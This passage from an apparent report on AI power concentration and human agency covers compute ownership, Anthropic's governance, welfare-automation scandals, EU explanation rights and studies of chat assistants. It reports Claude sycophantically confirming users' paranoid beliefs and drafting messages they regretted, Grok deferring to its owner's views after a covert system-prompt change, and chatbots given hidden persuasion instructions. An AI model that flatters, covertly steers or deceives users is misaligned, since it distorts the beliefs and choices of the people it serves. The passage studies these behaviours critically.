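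The most widely quoted figure, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), is that industry developed 87 of 2025's 95 notable models, or 91.6 percent, and academia just one. The research group Epoch AI picked the models by hand, so the count does not cover every model. It shows that universities have fallen far behind, but not that one or two companies dominate. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, and at least a dozen other companies released one or more.

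The supply of chips is much more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and chips designed by the American company Nvidia provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, give Nvidia 83 percent, but that is its share of spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, while Stanford HAI's figure covers chips already in existence.

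Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone held around a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share came from chips it designed itself. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two thirds of computing power, but this is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which Meta has about 10 percent.

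Owning computing power is different from using it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest went elsewhere, probably including to smaller developers and to the software that chooses what people see on social media.

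| What a few companies have | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 by OpenAI, Google and Alibaba | 44% |
| AI computing power on Nvidia chips | Over 60% |
| AI computing power owned by five cloud and internet companies | 71% |
| AI computing power used by five leading developers | Probably under 50% |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, sometimes from direct rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. A rival supplier could in principle use its position to put pressure on its customer, but it also needs the money.

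The developers' share of computing power may grow quickly. In one of Epoch's illustrative calculations, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and expand theirs by a third more each year than everyone else. Their share reaches about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Epoch does not present this as a forecast, and doubts that chip production could support such growth for long.

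### Eleven people and a board

Control of an AI developer can be far more concentrated than its ownership. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The filing created five classes of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). One share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide, and it belongs to a company owned by seven of Anthropic's co-founders. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also regards as a co-founder, is not among them (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

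Ordinary shareholders have the remaining 49.9 percent of the votes, so even someone who bought every ordinary share could not outvote a united group of founders. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic and also rent it much of the computing power it uses, but their shares normally carry no votes, so they have no say in choosing its directors.

Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, explains that the founders' share decides three of the company's seven directors, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. In October the trust had four members and one empty seat, so eleven people, seven founders and four trustees, could choose the entire board.

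These arrangements include some checks. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. That share loses its power once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. But only people inside the company and investors hold these checks, and people whose jobs or benefits may depend on Anthropic's models have no vote.

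Anthropic's defenders can reply that the structure is meant to let the founders refuse if investors push the company to release a model before it is safe. That may well be a good reason to limit shareholders' power, but it leaves the public dependent on the judgement of eleven people it did not choose. On Philip Pettit's account of domination, this dependence is a problem even if those people have good intentions. Vonk notes that government oversight is the main outside check left when shareholders cannot intervene.

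AI did not create this kind of control. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. AI makes such control more consequential, because a decision about one widely used model can affect many other organisations at once.

### Rivals and downloadable models

The best evidence against premise 4 is that no developer seems able to stay far ahead. According to Stanford figures reported by Quartz, Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, and the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. Developers also lose money when rivals overtake them. Mowshowitz links a slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to an impressive model from OpenAI.

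People can also avoid depending on the leading companies by downloading models from DeepSeek or Alibaba in China, Mistral in France or the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that models like DeepSeek's were not too far behind the best. A downloadable model may also be cheap to run if it is small, since smaller models generally need less computing power. Stanford HAI reports that the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 Think gets similar results to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, with about a ninetieth as many adjustable numbers.

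Hardware is also getting cheaper, with a dollar buying roughly 30 percent more computing each year, according to Epoch AI. Users do not necessarily pay less, since the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in 2026 as developers competed for them. Over time, though, falling costs let smaller organisations do things that only the largest could once afford. Goldfarb expects AI to spread as personal computers and mobile phones did, and by late 2024 about 40 percent of American adults under 65 had already used generative AI.

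This evidence makes it hard to argue that a single company will control AI simply because it built the best model first. It is weaker evidence against concentration in chips and data centres, because rival developers often depend on the same suppliers.

### Cheap access and control

A person can use a model for a few cents without controlling it. How much control they have depends largely on whether they use the developer's service or run their own copy.

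| | Customer of the developer's service | Someone with a downloaded copy | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | Yes, on the developer's terms | Yes, with suitable hardware | Yes |
| Keep a version after the developer withdraws it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adapt it to a new purpose | As far as the developer allows | Yes, if the licence permits it | Yes |
| See how customers in general use it | No | No | Only on its own service |
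| Repeat the original training | No | Rarely | Yes |

Downloading a model gives a hospital or small company real independence, because it can keep using that model even if the developer doubles its prices or changes how its newest model behaves. A customer of an online service has to accept such changes or switch providers. Stanford HAI found that developers offered 45 of 2025's 95 notable models only as a service.

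But a downloaded copy gives its user little control over future models. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the code they had used to train them, and made that code fully open for only four. A hospital can adapt the model it has, but it will probably have to wait for a developer to release a much better one. It may also need to rent the computers to run the new model from one of the five companies that own most of these computers.

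Competition still limits what developers can do to their customers. A bank that can choose between five good models can demand a lower price and leave a supplier that treats it badly. But the people the bank assesses have to deal with whichever model it picks, and if every bank picks the same one, trying another bank may not help.

Goldfarb is right that cheap AI makes individuals more capable. OQ could download a model to manage her money or even estimate her own credit risk. But lenders would have no reason to accept her estimate, however accurate, and would keep asking SCHUFA.

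## Losing the ability to understand and contest decisions

Switching lenders would not have helped OQ much if the new lender also asked SCHUFA for her score. She could still try to find out why the score was 85.96, improve it, or challenge it. People can lose one of these three abilities and keep another, so premise 5, that individuals lose agency, is easier to test by considering each one separately. Eric Loomis knew that the COMPAS assessment listed his 12 arrests, but he could not change them. Someone else might win an appeal on procedural grounds without ever learning why the original decision went against her.

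### The argument from autonomy

Being unable to plan for a decision can be a loss even if the decision is a good one. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job from a questionnaire. No team of people and no rival software picks better candidates. Rejected applicants can have their case reconsidered without AI, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who hopes to work for the government can't tell whether she should aim for higher grades, spend a year abroad or keep her post in the student union.

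Vaassen thinks that she has lost something important. His argument has four premises:

- A system is opaque to a person to the extent that she cannot grasp what causes its outputs.
- Knowing the causes of an output helps people to predict and influence it.
- People need to be able to predict and influence life-changing decisions if they are to shape their lives by their own plans, which is roughly what Vaassen means by autonomy.
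- Autonomy matters morally.

If all four are true, opacity in life-changing decisions is a moral problem even when the system is accurate and fair.

Vaassen counts something as a cause if changing it alone would change the result or its probability. Better references are a cause of getting a job in this sense, whether or not anyone can find "references" inside the model. One objection is that a short explanation of a complicated model may name the wrong cause. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has warned that explanations produced after the fact leave out details that may have been crucial. Vaassen replies that every explanation leaves things out, and that researchers need to test case by case whether such explanations are reliable. This is a fair answer for a system that stays the same for years, but it is less reassuring when the developer retrains the system every few weeks.

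Knowing the cause of a decision does not always let people influence it. Loomis, for example, could not change his past arrests. Knowing the cause can still help people predict decisions, so someone who learns that she has no chance of a government job can train for another one. But this is much less than the control that GOV-1's applicants want.

It is also doubtful how much people need this knowledge to run their own lives. Suppose GOV-1 fills 100 posts from 1,000 applicants, and the government announces that debating counts. All 1,000 may take up debating, and 900 will still be turned down. Vaassen can answer that each applicant could at least decide whether the job was worth the time spent debating. A harder objection is that human recruiters have always kept some of their reasons to themselves. Vaassen accepts that they threaten autonomy too, so AI makes matters worse only where its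 decisions are more opaque than those of the people it replaced. They may well be, because a learned model can favor things no applicant would think of, while most people can guess that a human recruiter likes good references.

Finally, autonomy can matter and still be outweighed. Vaassen lists several drawbacks of openness. Richer applicants can more easily buy whatever the system rewards, people may join a debating club without learning to debate, and experts who have to justify themselves to everyone may drop good reasons that few people can follow. He therefore claims only that autonomy has some weight, which leaves open how much accuracy a government should give up for it.

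The argument works best for jobs and credit, where people can prepare and try again. It is weaker for someone whom an agency accuses of cheating on benefits she received three years ago. She needs to know what the accusation is and how to answer it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Tens of thousands of Dutch parents could not understand or contest decisions about their childcare benefits. The Dutch tax office reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, depending on their income. From about 2005 to 2019, it wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they should have owed.

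From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a score between 0 and 1, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021.

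The official who reviewed an application was not told why the model had given it a high score. Parents did not know the model existed. They received demands for documents, often several times and without being told clearly what was missing, while their payments stopped. Some who later asked for their files got pages of blacked-out text.

Parents had to prove that they had paid their full share of childcare costs. If they could not, the tax office reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents have receipts for only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Under a proportional rule, they would keep ten twelfths of the €11,500 they can account for, or €9,583, and repay €417, but under the tax office's rule they had to repay all €10,000. Families that the tax office classed as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence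 also could not get an ordinary payment plan.

By 2025 the Dutch government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, out of nearly 70,000 who had come forward. Many had owed tens of thousands of euros, and some had lost their homes. A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed the tax office, ministers, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government resigned a month later.

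The model was responsible for only part of this, because other things also influenced whom officials investigated. In the best-known case, a team of fraud investigators became suspicious of a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. An advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded in 2019 that officials had been institutionally biased against these parents. There seems to be no reliable count of the victims the model selected.

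The tax office's interpretation of the law determined the size of the debts, and that interpretation was older than the model. The country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. If the office had picked families at random, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined them, though families without Dutch nationality would have been less likely to be picked. If it had kept the model but used a proportional rule, the family in the example would have faced an unfair check and a bill for €417.

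But opacity probably made things worse. An official who can't see why the computer flagged a family may assume the flag was justified. If the file had listed nationality as one of the reasons, some officials might have objected, and parents could have complained of discrimination years earlier.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did comparable damage without any machine learning. From 2015, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. Software compared the earnings that people on benefits reported every fortnight with the tax office's figure for the whole year. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better information, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

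In a simplified example, a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and receives $600 in benefits each fortnight. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming, so she earns $26,000 that year. The software averages this to $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If recipients may earn $200 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar, the software calculates that she was overpaid by $400 in each fortnight she claimed. It bills her 13 × $400 = $5,200, although she owes nothing.

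Robodebt's averaging calculation was simple arithmetic, but many recipients did not know it was the source of their debt because the letters did not explain it properly. To disprove the debt, they needed payslips from up to seven years earlier. Officials had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, but they had also asked employers for the actual figures, which recipients now had to find themselves.

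Some welfare recipients challenged their debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients never heard of the rulings. The scheme continued until Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was invalid.

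The judge who approved a later settlement found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "crude and cruel" in 2023 and found it neither fair nor legal.

The threat model therefore applies even to systems that people can understand. Robodebt's victims lost the ability to plan, because even honest reporting would not have protected them, and most lost any realistic chance of challenging the decisions. Secrecy and poor communication were enough to hide the basis of the accusations, which people in both countries had to disprove with records they might no longer have. The two scandals are strong evidence that people can lose agency to automated administration, but much weaker evidence about what complicated models add.

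### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this entitles people to an explanation of their own case. In 2022 Vaassen, following the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her colleagues, thought that it did not, and that a company could avoid the rule altogether by giving a human a minor part in the decision. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have since made both claims much harder to defend.

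The SCHUFA ruling in OQ's case requires a credit bureau to meet the GDPR's conditions if lenders "draw strongly" on its score, even when a bank employee signs off on the loan refusal. German consumers can still find the ruling hard to use, because they have to prove they meet the conditions for an explanation, and few know how a bank uses a score.

The second ruling arose after a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract following an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was especially puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. The Viennese authority responsible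 for enforcing this finding then decided that she had already received enough information.

The Court of Justice disagreed in February 2025. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its summary of the ruling, an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Under the full judgment, the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a company may not simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step in such detail that the person cannot follow. It must explain, briefly and clearly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

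The company had argued that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that the company could not decide for itself that secrecy came first, though it did not order the company to publish its algorithm. In a dispute, the company must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's rights against the company's in that case. A national law may not exclude trade secrets in advance from what people can request, as Austrian law had done. CK might never see the secret herself, but an independent body would, which did not happen in Loomis's case.

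### "With £3,000 more income you would have been accepted"

The court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, which states a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these explanations in 2017, partly because a company can give them without revealing how its model works.

Suppose a lender awards 2 points for each £1,000 of income and 3 for each year in the current job. It deducts 4 points for each £1,000 of debt and 6 for living in certain postcodes. Applicants need 60 points. A woman who earns £30,000, has spent four years in her job, owes £3,000 and lives in one of those postcodes gets 60 + 12 − 12 − 6 = 54. She would have reached 60 if she had earned £3,000 more, spent two more years in her job, owed £1,500 less or lived in a postcode without the deduction. The lender could give her any of these four explanations.

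| "You would have been accepted with ..." | What she could do about it |
|---|---|
| £3,000 more income | Ask for a raise or work longer hours |
| Two more years in your job | Wait |
| £1,500 less debt | Pay some of it off, if she has savings |
| A different postcode | Move, or complain that the rule is unfair |

All four counterfactual explanations are true, but one that helps someone plan may not help her challenge the decision. Paying off £1,500 may be the easiest option, while the postcode is most likely to interest a lawyer, since postcodes can stand in for ethnicity. The lender has an obvious reason to mention her income instead. She would then know how to get a loan, but not that she might have grounds for a complaint.

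Software that generates these explanations usually looks for the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on the person. Vaassen points out that some families would find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move house. He would prefer lenders to offer a range of realistic options, though he is not sure that this is feasible. It is feasible with four factors, but a model with hundreds of factors that affect one another could produce thousands of options, and someone would have to choose among them.

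The advice can also backfire. If the woman gets her extra £3,000 by moving to a new employer, she gains 6 points for income but loses the 12 she had for four years in her old job. Her score drops from 54 to 48. The explanation was correct as long as nothing else changed, but other things often do. The lender may also have raised its threshold to 65 points by the time she applies again.

She also can't learn from "£3,000 more income" what the lender believes about her now. If the £3,000 of debt belongs to a stranger with the same name, she needs to see her data to find the mistake. If the lender had corrected it, she would have had 66 points and got the loan.

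### Changes to these rights in 2026

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision's main elements and the part an AI system played in it. It covers high-risk systems in areas such as credit, employment and public benefits, where the decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. People make the request to the deployer, so CK could have put her questions to the phone company. Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 also covers partly automated decisions. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

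Few people will soon be able to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for most of the high-risk systems this right covers to 2 December 2027, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, but it depends on a system being high-risk, so a bank could probably dispute any request for an explanation it received before then.

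The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which it says would simplify the rules and save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The GDPR now prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects, with a few exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the proposal would instead allow them under certain conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

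Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed amendments to four past disputes. In one, brought by Uber drivers, the company had closed four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. For three of the drivers, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Its reviewers had not heard the drivers, and Uber could not show that the reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software. According to the study, Uber could reply under the amendments that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

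In another dispute, six drivers used their right of access to obtain data about how Uber matched, priced and rated them. The Commission's proposal would make it easier for companies to refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute. But workers often need the data to find out whether they have a case. The study comes from a trade union body and predicts how courts would apply a law that does not exist yet, so its conclusions are uncertain. Still, the proposed wording gives companies new arguments for refusing requests.

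EU governments have resisted some of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the redesigned rule on automated decisions from an early compromise. A later draft, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would let a company refuse an access request as abusive only if it could show that the person intended abuse. But it would still let a company automate a decision that a human could have made. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments settled their position in October 2026, and negotiations will begin once Parliament has agreed on its own. Until then, the existing rights remain in force.

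### When automation gives people more control

People can also lose agency when humans make the decisions. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, found that one judge in a Miami courthouse granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same courthouse granted it to 88 percent. Applicants can't plan for a difference like that, and it is hard to appeal on the grounds that another judge might have decided differently. A program at least gives the same answer to two people with the same file.

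Software can also speed up decisions without making them worse. Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2019) that American lenders with a largely automated online process handled mortgage applications about 20 percent faster than others, and that their loans did not default more often. An early refusal is more useful to a home buyer than a late one because she can still apply elsewhere.

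Sometimes automation removes the need to apply. In Michigan, people could ask a court to clear old criminal convictions from the public record. J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr reported in 2020 that only 6.5 percent of those eligible had done so within five years. The procedure was slow and complicated, and many people had never heard of it. Since April 2023 the state has used software to clear many convictions automatically. The people who benefit don't need to understand the program, because it does what most of them would have asked for.

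Consistency also makes mistakes easier to correct in bulk, as even Robodebt shows. The software had made the same mistake every time, so the government could search its records for debts that relied on averaging. In 2020 it announced refunds for 470,000 of them, and the recipients did not each have to prove their case. Dutch officials had used their own judgement in many of the childcare cases, so the compensation scheme has had to examine families' files individually, and it was still doing so in 2025.

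A mistake repeated in every case is easy to correct only after somebody has forced the government to admit it. Amato did so more than three years after the full scheme began, with free legal help. Carney's rulings could have forced that admission in 2017 if the tribunal had published them.

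## Losing independent judgement to AI assistants

Unlike the Dutch parents and the victims of Robodebt, who never asked for software to assess them, people choose to consult a chat assistant and can ignore its answer. Premise 5 can still apply to them if the assistant leaves them with worse judgement than they would have had alone. This may happen because they hand over decisions they should have made themselves, or because someone has given the assistant instructions they cannot see.

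### Beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A conversation with an assistant is disempowering if it moves her in any of these directions.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the area is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or she might know and care about the species, but give in during the conversation to the view that economic needs matter more. She might also understand the facts and hold to her values but, short of time, submit a public comment drafted by the assistant that does not say what she thinks. An assistant that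 talked a supporter of the development into opposing it would disempower her just as much.

The definition takes a person's circumstances as given. Even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense if he understands his position and acts on his own values. The definition therefore covers two parts of agency, understanding and choosing, but leaves out the ability to contest what others decide. It is also narrower than gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as a whole.

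Losing a skill is disempowering when a person's own judgement depends on it, as when someone can no longer tell whether a friend is treating her badly. A sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because she still knows where she is and goes where she wants. Deferring to others can be sensible, as when children defer to their parents, but it becomes disempowering if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or unwanted actions.

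Authentic values are the hardest part of the definition to apply. People sometimes change their priorities because of a good argument and sometimes because they gave in to pressure, and a transcript rarely shows which. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to it.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

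The researchers analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had software read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears a rare disease because of common symptoms. The rating is "none" if Claude points out that many conditions cause those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it simply confirms the user's diagnosis.

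The table gives Anthropic's rates. The last column applies the severe rate to an assumed 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 77,000 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
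| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

These figures are for conversations, and the number of people is probably smaller, because someone in a crisis may come back several times a day. One conversation can also appear in more than one row. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that other assistants behave like Claude and attract similar users, which nobody has shown.

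When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what they already suspected. It seldom made things up. In some severe cases, it answered "CONFIRMED" to people who thought that relatives or intelligence services were watching them. When it risked distorting value judgements, it often judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". When it risked distorting actions, it wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic interests, and sometimes told them to wait three or four hours before sending them.

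Most of these users had asked for this, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?". Anthropic concludes that they gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. That seems a fair description of the conversations, but it understates Anthropic's own part, since it trains Claude and so influences how Claude responds to such questions.

The rate varied widely by topic. Opus rated about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential, and roughly 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. If people start asking assistants about relationships as often as about software, the overall rate will rise even if the answers get no worse.

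Severe ratings are so rare that a small error rate could distort their count. When a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales to check Opus, Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. In the main study, about 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for distorted beliefs. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the 110,000 conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations could not rule this out. Other errors could make the counts too low. In a separate test, the smaller model discarded about 12 percent of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise, and they are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

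### From potential to actual harm

A patient depends on her doctor to treat her illness and to explain it to her. Sharma and colleagues say this dependence creates a potential for disempowerment but does no harm if the doctor acts in her interest. To estimate actual harm, they had Opus look for signs that users had acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice.

It found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 percent of all conversations (about 1 in 2,100), for actions in 0.018 percent (about 1 in 5,600), and for value judgements in none. Some people ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of theories Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

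Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. That is plausible for regret, but the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the harm Claude caused. A man convinced that his neighbours are spying on him might have found agreement on an internet forum instead, and friends also help each other write messages they later regret.

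To measure the trend over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. People were discussing personal topics more often, but the share also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have complained about them less, so other kinds of conversation made up more of the sample. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

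Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement. Users who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation well, presumably because they did not know the belief was false.

This matters because developers use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented requests designed to elicit disempowering ones. When they chose the answers that the preference model scored highest, the share of disempowering answers stayed about the same, so training with this preference model would not solve the problem.

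Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's models did the rating. The company deserves some credit for publishing unflattering results about its product, and the researchers released their rating instructions for others to use. But outsiders cannot read the conversations to check the results. An independent team would need a developer's permission to repeat the study, which illustrates the knowledge gap in premise 2.

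### The Grok incident

A developer can also decide in advance what the assistant will favour, either in training or through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users normally cannot see this prompt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only two of seven leading developers, Anthropic and xAI, were publishing their assistants' system prompts in July 2025. Anthropic's published version left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

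xAI had started publishing its prompts because of an embarrassing incident. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. One of the people who got such a reply had asked about a baseball player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not disclose who had done it or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly suppressed answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation.

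After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok around the clock (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies. xAI's explanation quoted an instruction telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reports that this instruction did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so readers had no guarantee that it matched the prompt in use.

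Even an accurate copy of a system prompt can fail to reveal a slant. In the same month, xAI admitted that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, sometimes searched for the views of Musk or the company. In an explanation quoted by Willison, xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and should match its maker's. The company then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to reach its own conclusions. Someone reading the prompt before this change would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

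The May incident shows how few people it takes to change what a widely used assistant tells everyone, since one person apparently got around the company's review. On Philip Pettit's account, Grok's users are exposed to this power even when nobody exercises it. But the incident is poor evidence that hidden instructions change what people believe, because the change was so crude that users noticed it within hours.

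### Experiments with hidden instructions

People might not notice a subtler slant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a large catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

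| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

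The last column averages how accurately people could name the promoted books, counting those who noticed nothing as zero. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as with the search engine. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

Afterwards, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, so most people stood by their choice. However, being steered did them little harm, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were probably as good as the rest. A real sponsor may pay most to promote what people would otherwise not choose.

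Hidden political persuasion seems to be much harder. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest experiment so far. The researchers built their own assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some voters' assistants had hidden instructions to argue against the voter's existing view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other voters used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end.

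Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), compared with 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations) for one open conversation. In a hypothetical referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by one point, a shift too small to distinguish from no effect.

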